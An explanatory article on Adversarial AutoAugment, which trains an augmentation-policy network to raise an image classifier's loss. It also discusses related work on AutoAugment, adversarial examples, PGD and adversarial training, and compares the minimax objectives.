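# Adversarial AutoAugment: training a model together with an adversarial data augmentation policy, and how this relates to adversarial robustness

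## What are augmentation policies and adversarial examples?

Data augmentation means training a machine learning model on altered copies of its training data. Image alterations are mostly simple, such as mirroring a photograph, tilting it or changing its colours, and nearly all modern image classifiers are trained this way. Engineers long chose the alterations and their strengths by hand, and from about 2018 search algorithms took over part of the job. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives these choices to a second neural network, which is rewarded when the classifier does worse. The word "adversarial" is also used in research on attacks, where it describes tiny, deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier get it wrong. The two lines of research share some vocabulary and mathematics but have rather different purposes.

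### Training, overfitting and augmentation

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label. The loss measures how bad that output is. It is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label $y$. This is almost zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training works by gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of images, calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and training often takes hundreds of epochs.

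Over many passes through the training images, a large network can push its training loss close to zero, partly by memorising accidental details that don't help on new images. This is called overfitting, and it shows up as higher accuracy on the training images than on test images the network never trained on.

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of images that keep their original labels. If you flip a photograph of a car, rotate it ten degrees or darken it, each copy still shows a car, so it can go into training with the label "car" and pixel values that are new to the network. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, describe this as teaching a model about invariances, meaning changes that don't affect the right answer. Engineers can also build some invariances into a network's architecture, but adding altered images is usually easier. In the 2012 network AlexNet,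 cropping, flipping and colour changes cut the error rate by about 1%, according to Yang, Sinnott and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification*.

An alteration must leave the image's label correct, a requirement known as label preservation. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Mirroring is harmful for digits but not for cars, a large enough shift pushes the object out of the frame, and a colour change can erase the one feature that separates two species of bird. Yang and colleagues note that rotations of 1 to 30 degrees help in most classification tasks, while large ones are usually unsafe. The right choice of alterations therefore depends on the dataset and on how strong the alterations are, which is why people wanted to automate it.

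Most of the experiments use the same few datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cars, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, which leaves 500 training images per class. ImageNet is far larger and has full-sized photographs, and most researchers use a version with 1,000 classes. SVHN contains house numbers cropped from Google Street View, and its images of digits are a useful contrast to the other datasets.

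### How AutoAugment searched for a policy

An augmentation policy is a rule, or a probability distribution, that determines which transformations the training images undergo and how strongly. In AutoAugment, which Cubuk and colleagues introduced at Google in 2018, a policy consists of five sub-policies, each a pair of operations applied in sequence to a single image. Each operation has a probability of being applied and a magnitude, which is its strength on a ten-step scale. The scale covers angles up to 30 degrees either way for rotation, and factors from 0.1 to 1.9 for brightness, where 0 would give a black image and 1 leaves the image unchanged. A few operations, such as inverting the colours, have no adjustable magnitude.

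One sub-policy that the search found for CIFAR-10 rotates the image with probability 0.7 at magnitude 2, then shifts it sideways with probability 0.3 at magnitude 9. About half (0.7 × 0.7) of the images given this sub-policy are only rotated slightly, and about a fifth are unchanged. Training picks one sub-policy at random for each image in every batch, so the same image appears in many versions over a training run.

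A policy contains ten operations, each with one of 16 types, 10 magnitudes and 11 probabilities, so there are roughly $2.9 \times 10^{32}$ possible policies. AutoAugment searches this space in a separate stage before the final training. A small recurrent network, the controller, outputs 30 choices in sequence, which set the type, probability and magnitude of each operation. A classifier, the child model, then trains from scratch under that policy. Its accuracy on a validation set, images kept out of its training, becomes the controller's reward. No gradient runs from that accuracy back to the controller, so Cubuk and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of choices followed by a high reward and lowers the probability of those followed by a low one. The search stops after about 15,000 policies. AutoAugment then joins the five best policies into one list of 25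 sub-policies and uses it throughout the final training.

Training 15,000 classifiers on the full data was infeasible, so the search used proxy tasks, which are smaller versions of the real problem. For CIFAR-10, the child model was a small network trained for 120 epochs on 4,000 images instead of 50,000. For ImageNet, the proxy dataset had 6,000 images from 120 classes. Even so, the search took 5,000 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, or about 20 GPU-minutes per policy, and 15,000 GPU-hours for ImageNet.

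The learned policies improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the test error of Wide-ResNet-28-10, a standard network, fell from 3.9% with flips and crops to 2.6%. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ResNet-50, also a standard network, rose from 76.3% to 77.6%. The policies also make sense. On CIFAR-10, the search mostly used colour changes and almost never inverted an image. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it frequently used inversion and shearing (slanting the image), which fits because house numbers can be slanted and in any combination of colours.

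It is less clear how much of this was due to the search. Cubuk and colleagues also trained the same network with policies drawn entirely at random, and the error averaged 3.1%. They took this as a sign that even random policies help, since the plain baseline had an error of 3.9%. But their recipe also includes Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, and Cutout without any policy also gave 3.1%. On those figures, random policies brought no average improvement over Cutout alone, and the search lowered the error by half a percentage point.

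*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by several of the same people, suggests that even this half point needs no elaborate search, because random transformations do nearly as well as learned ones once their strength is tuned. The method picks $N$ transformations for each image uniformly at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at one shared magnitude $M$. A small grid search on the actual task sets $N$ and $M$. On CIFAR-10 with Wide-ResNet-28-10, RandAugment reached 97.3% accuracy, compared with 97.4% for AutoAugment. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, both reached 77.6%.

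### Why a fixed policy may fit badly

The same RandAugment experiments exposed a weakness in proxy tasks. Cubuk and colleagues trained networks of seven widths on CIFAR-10 and found that the best magnitude rose steadily with network size. It also rose with the size of the training set, even though small datasets overfit more and might be expected to need stronger augmentation. They tentatively suggested that heavy distortion obscures the limited signal in a small dataset. A search on a small network and 4,000 images will therefore tend to choose a magnitude that is too low for the real task. The original AutoAugment paper had reported that its policies seemed insensitive to the number of proxy images and never hurt when moved to another dataset. These findings are compatible, since a policy can help on every dataset and still be weaker than the best one.

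The other difficulty is that AutoAugment uses the same policy throughout training, although a network at epoch 5 is very different to train from the same network at epoch 200. Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed policy keeps giving the network the same range of variants of each image, so in a long run it overfits to those too. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) had already replaced the fixed policy with a schedule that changes from epoch to epoch, and the magnitudes in its learned schedules grew as training went on. But it learned these schedules on proxy tasks, so they may not match the pace at which the real network trains.

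The argument is plausible, but there was little evidence for it in 2019. RandAugment, with a single shared magnitude and no learned schedule, matched Population Based Augmentation, which learns a schedule in advance, on CIFAR-100 (83.3% for both on Wide-ResNet-28-10) and came within 0.1 points of it on CIFAR-10. These results gave little sign that changing the policy over time matters a great deal. Adversarial AutoAugment instead adjusts the policy during the real training run, in response to the losses of the network it is training.

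### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network give almost any answer they chose by changing a correctly classified image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. For example, they altered images of a school bus and a temple so that the network classified both as ostriches. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise does not have this effect. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could barely read them, while much smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

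*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples mostly to many small changes adding up. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose it has $n$ inputs, its weights have average size $m$, and an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers each input with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. The sum then increases by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ the sum increases by about 96 times the size of an average weight, although no single pixel has changed visibly. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

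The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attack may make. If a network correctly assigns image $x$ to class $y$, then $z$ is an adversarial example when the network assigns $z$ to a different class and the distance between $x$ and $z$ is at most $\epsilon$. The most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps. The main alternative, the $\ell_2$ norm, is straight-line distance and limits the total change. A claim of robustness is hard to interpret unless it states both the norm and the budget.

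Attackers find adversarial examples using gradients, as in training, but they change the pixels to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget, calculates whether increasing or decreasing each pixel value would raise the loss, and moves every value one small step in that direction. PGD then moves any value outside the budget back to the edge (the "projection") and repeats the procedure, often dozens of times. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is a cruder version that takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

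### Adversarial training

The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that has been standard since:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\delta$ for the change to the image and $S$ for the set of changes within the budget. The inner problem is to find the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the average loss low under those changes. In practice the two steps alternate. PGD attacks the current network on a batch of images, the network is trained for one ordinary step on the attacked images, and PGD then attacks the updated network on the next batch.

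PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, without outliers. This is good evidence, but not proof, that no attack using only gradients will do much better. Their best CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 46% of test images under the strongest attacks they tried, which was far more than earlier defences had managed but still poor for practical use. Later work also found robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images declines as adversarial training continues.

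Adversarial training is a kind of data augmentation. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ordinary augmentation uses changes that might well occur in the test images, such as a small shift, while adversarial training uses changes that would almost never occur by accident and that expose flaws in the network. In their experiment on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. Training on such examples reduced this to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% to 90%.

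In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues criticized ordinary augmentation for drawing its distortions from the same distribution throughout training. They proposed using tiny pixel changes to adapt it to the model's current weaknesses. Adversarial AutoAugment has much the same aim but uses rotations and colour shifts.

### Three things "robust" can mean

Papers on augmentation and papers on attacks both promise "robust" models and often mean different things by it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separated the main senses:

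- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right. Strictly it is not robustness at all, but papers that speak of "robust features" often have only this number to show for them.
- Corruption robustness is average accuracy under natural damage such as noise, blur, snow or fog. Nobody designs the damage with a particular model in mind.
- Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model gets right under the worst change within a stated budget, where the attacker tailors the change to the model and the image.

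Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images, and CIFAR-10-C, which does the same to CIFAR-10's test images. Models are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions, because the benchmarks measure how well models handle corruptions they have not seen.

A method can succeed in one of these three senses and fail in another. Error on clean ImageNet images fell steeply between AlexNet in 2012 and the ResNets a few years later, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in how much accuracy the networks lost when the images were corrupted. They also found that an adversarial defence that other researchers had already broken still made predictions noticeably steadier under everyday changes such as small movements and shifts in brightness.

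Robust accuracy is also the hardest of the three to measure, because a weak attack makes any model look robust. Even PGD can fail, because when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and the attack stalls, even if an adversarial example lies close by. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack. It combines two improved versions of PGD that set their own step size with two other kinds of attack, one of which needs no gradients, and the user doesn't have to tune anything. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in nearly every case, and lower by more than 10% for 13 models. Any robust accuracy from before 2020 that was measured with PGD alone therefore deserves some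 suspicion.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for defences. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that current models combining images and text remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that an attacker needs gradients only from the part of the model that processes the image.

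Defences still reduce clean accuracy in most settings. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the robust models scored 27% to 64% under AutoAttack, and all were less accurate than their ordinary counterparts on clean images. The gap was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points for the directly matched pairs. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 was the only setting in which some robust models matched the ordinary ones.

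## How does Adversarial AutoAugment train the policy and the model together?

Adversarial AutoAugment trains two networks in a single run. The target network learns to classify images, and the policy network picks the augmentation policies for those images, with the target network's loss as its reward. Researchers had already trained adversaries of this kind for object detection and human pose estimation. Gradients don't pass through most choices of image operation, a problem those researchers ran into and Zhang and colleagues also had to solve.

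### Earlier adversaries

An object detector finds and names the objects in a picture. Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017) argued in *A-Fast-RCNN* that some ways of hiding an object are so rare that even a large dataset will hardly contain them. For example, photographs often show a car partly behind another car, but rarely a car behind an air conditioner. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two small networks to produce hard cases while the detector was learning. Both networks changed the features, the grid of numbers that the detector's early layers compute for one region of the image, because this worked better than changing the pixels.

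A masking network hid parts of the object. It rated every position in the grid, and the program then set a third of the positions to zero, choosing them at random from the half with the highest ratings. A rotation network turned four groups of features, each by its own angle. Wang and colleagues capped the rotation at 10 degrees because otherwise the network easily turned objects upside down, usually the hardest view to recognise. When all the features shared one angle, the network often used the largest one available.

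Their comparison of masking strategies on a standard detection benchmark is still useful. The detector scored 57.0 without masks, 57.3 with random masks, 57.5 with a masking network trained in advance and then frozen, and 57.7 with an exhaustive search for the worst mask at each step. Training the masking network jointly with the detector gave 58.5. The whole range is only 1.5 points, but most of the gain appeared when the adversary kept learning. As a side effect, the detector mistook a wheelchair for a bicycle after the adversary hid the wheels of bicycles.

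*Jointly Optimize Data Augmentation and Network Training* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2018) trained an adversary alongside a network for human pose estimation, which locates a person's joints in a photograph. The adversary controlled scaling, rotation and occlusion. For each image, it output separate probabilities over seven ranges of scaling, nine ranges of rotation, and the 16 cells of a coarse grid of features, of which the program hid one or two. When the adversary instead output a scaling and rotation directly, it drifted towards turning people upside down, and training collapsed. Sampling from probabilities kept enough variety to avoid this.

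Peng and colleagues had no gradient from the pose network back to the adversary, so they updated the adversary's probabilities by comparing losses. They altered each image once according to those probabilities and once at random. If the adversary's version had the higher loss, they raised the probability of the range it had sampled from $P$ to $(1+\alpha)P$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and lowered the others to compensate. If the random version had the higher loss, they lowered the probability of the sampled range instead. A third of every batch received only ordinary random augmentation, so that the pose network also trained on normal cases. On the validation images of their main dataset, the share of joints the network located correctly rose from 87.0% to 87.8%.

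### What the policy network chooses

Unlike both earlier adversaries, which took features of each image as input and could choose a different alteration for each one, the policy network in Adversarial AutoAugment takes no image as input. It outputs policies that each apply to the whole training set for one epoch, and its only feedback about the target network is one loss value per policy. But it can choose from a much larger set of alterations, which Zhang and colleagues took from AutoAugment. The ranges below are the ones Cubuk and colleagues published for images 331 pixels wide.

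| Kind of change | Operation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | ShearX, ShearY (slanting) | a rate of up to 0.3 either way |
| Geometric | TranslateX, TranslateY (shifting) | up to 150 pixels either way |
| Geometric | Rotate | up to 30 degrees either way |
| Colour | AutoContrast, Equalize, Invert | no adjustable strength |
| Colour | Solarize | inverts pixel values above a threshold |
| Colour | Posterize | keeps 4 to 8 bits per pixel value |
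| Colour and detail | Contrast, Color, Brightness, Sharpness | a factor from 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Covering | Cutout | a grey square with sides of up to 60 pixels |
| Mixing | SamplePairing | blends in another image with a weight of up to 0.4 |

As in AutoAugment, a policy has five sub-policies of two operations each, and each operation has one of ten magnitudes. AutoAugment also gives each operation a probability of being applied. Adversarial AutoAugment drops this probability because its average effect only shows over several epochs, and the policy network gets its feedback after one. Every image that draws a sub-policy containing a rotation of magnitude 9, for example, is now rotated by that amount.

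The policy network therefore makes 20 choices, two for each of ten operations. It is a small LSTM with one layer of 100 units, a type of recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. At the first step it outputs a probability for each of the 16 operation types, and the program samples one. The network then receives that choice, encoded as a list of 32 numbers, and outputs a probability for each of the ten magnitudes. The type and magnitude of the second operation are chosen in the same way to complete a sub-policy, and the process repeats until there are five sub-policies. Later choices can depend on earlier ones, so the network could in principle learn that a strong shift combines poorly with a strong rotation.

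Each operation has 16 × 10 = 160 possible settings, and a policy has ten operations, so the search space contains

$$|S| = (16 \times 10)^{10} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{22}$$

policies. This slightly overstates the variety, because three operations have no magnitude and the order of the five sub-policies makes no difference. Removing the probabilities made the space about 26 billion times smaller than AutoAugment's, but it is still far too large to search thoroughly.

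### One epoch of training

Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure as an algorithm with two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per epoch and the inner loop once per batch. A single epoch goes as follows:

1. The policy network samples $M$ policies, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_M$, which stay in use for the whole epoch. In the main experiments $M$ is 8.
2. The program takes a batch of $N$ images and makes $M$ altered versions of it, one with each policy. Within a version, every image gets one of that policy's five sub-policies at random.
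3. The target network takes one training step on all $N \times M$ altered images together.
4. The program adds each policy's loss on this batch to a running average for that policy, then returns to step 2 with the next batch.
5. After the last batch, the program normalises the $M$ average losses against each other and updates the policy network once.

The next epoch begins with $M$ new policies from the updated policy network. In their survey, Yang and colleagues describe the method as applying one sub-policy to each batch, but Zhang and colleagues choose one for each image. Zhang and colleagues also describe AutoAugment's final step of joining the five best policies into a list of 25 sub-policies, but their algorithm doesn't include or need this step because the target network has finished training when the search ends.

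The update to the target network in step 3 is ordinary gradient descent on a larger batch:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{M N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_{w} L\big[F(\tau_m(x_n), w_t),\, y_n\big]$$

Here $w_t$ denotes the target network's weights after $t$ training steps, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. $F$ is the target network, $x_n$ is the $n$-th image in the batch, $y_n$ is its label, and $\tau_m(x_n)$ is the image after policy $m$ has altered it. $L$ is the loss, and $\nabla_w$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The minus sign makes the step lower the loss. All eight versions of an image have the same label $y_n$, however much a policy has distorted them.

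Each batch includes eight versions of every image, so a batch of 128 images becomes 1,024 on CIFAR-10, and 2,048 become 16,384 on ImageNet. The number of steps per epoch and the learning rate stay the same. Averaging over the eight versions makes the gradient less noisy, as earlier work on enlarged batches had already shown without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues expected the enlarged batch to increase overfitting too, and used harder policies to counter it.

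Adversarial AutoAugment chose $M$ by training Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 policies. Accuracy rose quickly up to 8 policies and very little after that. This experiment can't show why 8 is better than 2, because raising $M$ both enlarges the target network's batch and gives the policy network more policies to compare.

Sharing batches also makes the policies easier to compare. All eight act on the same images and the same target network, so differences in their average losses reflect the policies much more than chance. Obtaining these losses takes almost no extra computation, because the target network already computes them for training. Adversarial AutoAugment therefore needs no child models, and because it scores policies on the training images, it doesn't have to hold any back for validation.

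### Updating the policy network without a gradient through the images

Gradient descent works for a network's weights because they can change by small amounts, but the policy network chooses operations from a list. There are no intermediate operations between "rotate" and "invert", and several operations, such as Posterize, change pixel values in jumps. Differentiation therefore cannot show which operation would have produced a higher loss.

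Wang and colleagues had trained one network to rotate a detector's features and another to mask them. Rotated features change smoothly with the angle, so they could pass the detector's gradient back to the rotation network. They couldn't do this with masks made of zeros and ones, so for the masking network they drew on REINFORCE, a 1992 method that needs only samples and their rewards. They kept the masks that lowered the detector's score the most and trained the masking network to reproduce them.

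Zhang and colleagues use REINFORCE itself. The policy network should raise the expected loss of the target network, $J(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy network's weights. An expected loss is a sum over all possible policies of each policy's probability $p(\tau)$ times its loss $L(\tau)$. Changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities but leaves the loss under any given policy alone, so the gradient falls only on the probabilities:

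$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{\tau} L(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta\, p(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\, L(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(\tau)$$

The last step uses the fact that the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$. It looks like a cosmetic change, but it turns the sum into an average over policies weighted by their own probabilities. The program can estimate such an average by sampling a few policies, with no need to go through all $10^{22}$. The update is then

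$$\theta_{e+1} = \theta_e + \beta \, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \tilde{L}_m \, \nabla_\theta \log p_m$$

where $e$ counts epochs, $\beta$ is the policy network's learning rate, $p_m$ is the probability with which the network sampled policy $m$, and $\tilde{L}_m$ is that policy's average loss after normalisation. The plus sign makes the network an adversary, since its weights move in the direction that makes high-loss policies more likely.

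The probability $p_m$ is the product of the probabilities of the 20 individual choices, so $\log p_m$ is a sum of 20 terms, and the same $\tilde{L}_m$ multiplies all of them. If a policy contains one very damaging operation and nine harmless ones, the update makes all ten more likely. Only repeated sampling can separate them, because the harmless operations also appear in easy policies and lose probability there.

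Sampling only eight policies out of so many makes the gradient very noisy. The averaging in step 4 reduces one source of this noise. The loss on a single batch of 128 images depends a lot on which images are in it, whereas the epoch average on CIFAR-10 covers all 50,000 training images under each policy. But averaging also delays the feedback. The target network changes during the epoch, especially early in training, so the policy network learns which policies were hard over the past epoch as a whole.

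Zhang and colleagues also added an entropy penalty to stop the policy network from settling too quickly on a few options. Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread, and the penalty discourages very uneven ones. Its weight is 0.00001, the same as in AutoAugment. The 20 choices together have an entropy of about 51 when every option is equally likely, so the term adds at most about 0.0005, compared with normalised losses of around 1. It seems too small to be the main reason the policies stay varied.

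REINFORCE is still used to train adversaries of this type. *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026) describes a policy network trained this way, with the detector's loss as the reward. Like Peng and colleagues' adversary, this network chooses a policy for each input image, and it can also change small regions of the image.

### A worked update

Suppose $M$ is 4 and the policies end an epoch with average losses of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.4. Zhang and colleagues say they normalise the losses across the policies but give no formula. The usual method is to standardise them by subtracting the mean (1.1 here) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.22).

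The table shows how one update changes the probabilities in a hypothetical, much simpler policy network that stores one score for each of these four policies and starts with all four equally likely. The update uses $\beta = 1$, which is far larger than a real learning rate, to make the changes visible.

| Policy | Average loss | Standardised loss | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
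| 1 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.45 | 25% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.8 | −1.34 | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.34 | 25% | 34% |

Policies 1 and 4 become more likely because they were harder than average, while policies 2 and 3 become less likely. In the real network, all policies share the same weights, so the update also makes unsampled policies more likely if they resemble policy 4, such as those that use the same strong rotation.

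Subtracting the mean matters more in the real network than in this small example. Cross-entropy loss is never negative, so without the subtraction, training would reinforce every sampled policy, even the easiest one. AutoAugment dealt with this by subtracting a running average of earlier rewards. That would work less well in adversarial training, because the target network's loss falls over the run and a policy from epoch 100 would look easy next to one from epoch 5. Comparing policies only within their own epoch removes that trend.

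Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how far apart the losses are. Losses of 1.101, 1.099, 1.097 and 1.103 would produce the same standardised values as in the table, and therefore the same update. This keeps the step size steady when the policies differ clearly in hardness, but when they are about equally hard, chance differences move the policy network as strongly as real ones would. Averaging the losses over an epoch makes this less likely, but chance still affects which policies are compared.

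### How many policies does a run try?

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues trained for 120 epochs with eight policies in each, so the policy network tried 120 × 8 = 960 policies in total. That is less than one in $10^{19}$ of the possible ones. The CIFAR runs were longer:

| Dataset and target network | Epochs | Policies tried |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all three networks | 120 | 960 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 200 | 1,600 |
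| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake and PyramidNet | 600 | 4,800 |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake and PyramidNet | 1,200 | 9,600 |

AutoAugment sampled about 15,000 policies for each dataset. Zhang and colleagues also calculate the number of possible policy sequences over a training run as $|S|$ raised to the number of epochs. For ImageNet, with one policy per epoch, this number has more than 2,600 digits. It includes every sequence the policy network could have produced, so it has little bearing on how much the network searched.

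960 samples are too few for the policy network to find the hardest policy, or even to learn much about pairs of operations. A sub-policy has 160 × 160 = 25,600 possible settings, and 960 policies contain only 4,800 sub-policies, so most settings never come up. But those policies also contain 9,600 single operations, or about 600 of each type if the choices are roughly even. That may be enough to learn broad tendencies, for example that shifting an image raises the loss more than sharpening it, or that magnitude 9 is harder than magnitude 2.

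The target network also takes far more training steps than the policy network. On ImageNet, it takes roughly 600 steps per epoch, or about 70,000 over the run, while the policy network takes only 120 in total. Zhang and colleagues train the policy network with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With their initial rate of 0.00035, a weight would move by about 0.04 in 120 steps even if every step went in the same direction. For comparison, Cubuk and colleagues started their controller's weights at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. This calculation is rough, and many small changes can add up, but it suggests that the policy network may stay fairly close to its random starting point, particularly on ImageNet.

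### How the policies changed during training

Zhang and colleagues tracked the policies over the 600 epochs of a PyramidNet run on CIFAR-10, averaging the choices over five epochs at a time. Vertical shifts, rotation, Posterize and SamplePairing gradually became more common. Large magnitudes did too, but small ones still had a considerable share at the end. They also report that magnitudes rose on ImageNet with ResNet-50, and that shifts, shears and rotations were common there. One example sub-policy from this run is a rotation of magnitude 9 followed by a sharpness change of magnitude 7.

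AutoAugment mostly chose colour changes from the same 16 operations on CIFAR-10, and shears rarely appeared in its good policies. The two results are compatible because AutoAugment favoured operations that improved accuracy on validation images, while the adversary favours those that raise the loss on training images. Moving or turning an object may well make it harder for a network to classify than changing its colour does, without being more useful for training.

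The rise in magnitudes is consistent with the policy network adapting to the target network, but doesn't prove it. Adaptation would explain the rise because the target network's loss on mild changes falls as it trains on them, so only stronger changes still produce a high loss. However, a policy network that starts with even probabilities and receives a higher reward for stronger distortion would drift towards stronger distortion even if the target network never changed. Clearer evidence of adaptation would be the policy network choosing an operation less often after the target network had learned to handle it.

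Peng and colleagues came closer to showing this in pose estimation. They plotted the pose network's loss at each angle of rotation and compared it with the probabilities their adversary assigned to those angles. The two curves had similar shapes at different stages of training. As the network became better at handling rotated people, its loss evened out across the angles, and so did the adversary's probabilities. With ordinary random rotation, the loss curve kept much the same shape throughout training.

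Some magnitudes stay small in the policies that Zhang and colleagues plotted, so those policies don't push every transformation to its limit and ruin the images. They take this as a sign that their method avoids such extremes, but the reason could be that the policy network had learned only a weak preference.

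## What kind of minimax game is this?

Adversarial AutoAugment and adversarial training are both minimax games in which one player lowers a loss and the other raises it. The policy network in Adversarial AutoAugment chooses for all images at once, so it can raise the average loss much less than the adversary in adversarial training, which chooses for each image separately. If the policy network solved its side of the game exactly, it would apply the same pair of operations to the whole training set. The real network did not come close to doing this, and the convergence theorems for such games don't apply to it.

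### Three objectives

Let $\ell(\tau, x, w)$ be the loss of a target network with weights $w$ on image $x$ after alteration $\tau$. Let $S$ be the set of alterations the adversary may use, and let $\mathbb{E}_x$ be the average over the training images.

| Adversary's choice | Objective |
|---|---|
| One alteration per image | $\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \max_{\tau \in S} \ell(\tau, x, w) \big]$ |
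| One policy shared by all images | $\min_w \; \max_{\tau \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ \ell(\tau, x, w) \big]$ |
| A network with weights $\theta$ that takes the image as input | $\min_w \; \max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\tau \mid x)} \big[ \ell(\tau, x, w) \big]$ |

Adversarial training uses the per-example objective, where $S$ is the set of pixel changes within the perturbation budget. The maximum is inside the average, so the adversary chooses a perturbation separately for each image. In *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) wrote Adversarial AutoAugment's goal as the shared objective, which has the maximum outside the average.

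Peng and colleagues' adversary for pose estimation takes features of each image as input, as in the last row. So does the adversary in *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which sets the parameters of a pixel attack for each image. *LAS-AT* writes the maximum over $\theta$ inside the average, which would give the network different weights for every image. But its algorithm trains one set of weights on all images, so the maximum belongs outside the average.

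The shared maximum can never exceed the per-example one. Take any fixed policy. On each image, its loss is at most the loss under the worst alteration for that image, so its average loss is at most the average of those worst cases. This is true of every policy, including the hardest:

$$\max_{\tau \in S} \mathbb{E}_x[\ell(\tau,x,w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\tau \in S} \ell(\tau,x,w)\Big]$$

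An input-conditioned adversary falls between the two, as long as its network can output the same policy for every image.

In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), Mummadi, Brox and Metzen proved this inequality for universal perturbations, which are single patterns of pixel changes that fool a classifier on many images. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021) uses the shared objective for patches pasted at random positions. This is a little closer to augmentation, which also changes images partly at random.

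The inequality applies only to adversaries that use the same set $S$. In practice, PGD makes tiny pixel changes while the policy network makes large rotations and shifts, so the inequality doesn't rank the two methods.

### Two images and two transformations

Suppose the training set has two images and the adversary can either rotate or darken them. The losses are as follows:

| | Rotation | Darkening | Worst for this image |
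|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Image B | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.90 |

A per-example adversary rotates A and darkens B, for an average loss of 1.9. A shared adversary does best by rotating both, for an average loss of 1.25. Choosing between the two transformations at random with equal probability gives 1.175, so the shared adversary improves on random choice by only 0.075, compared with 0.725 for the per-example adversary. An input-conditioned network that picks the harder transformation 90% of the time would get about 1.76.

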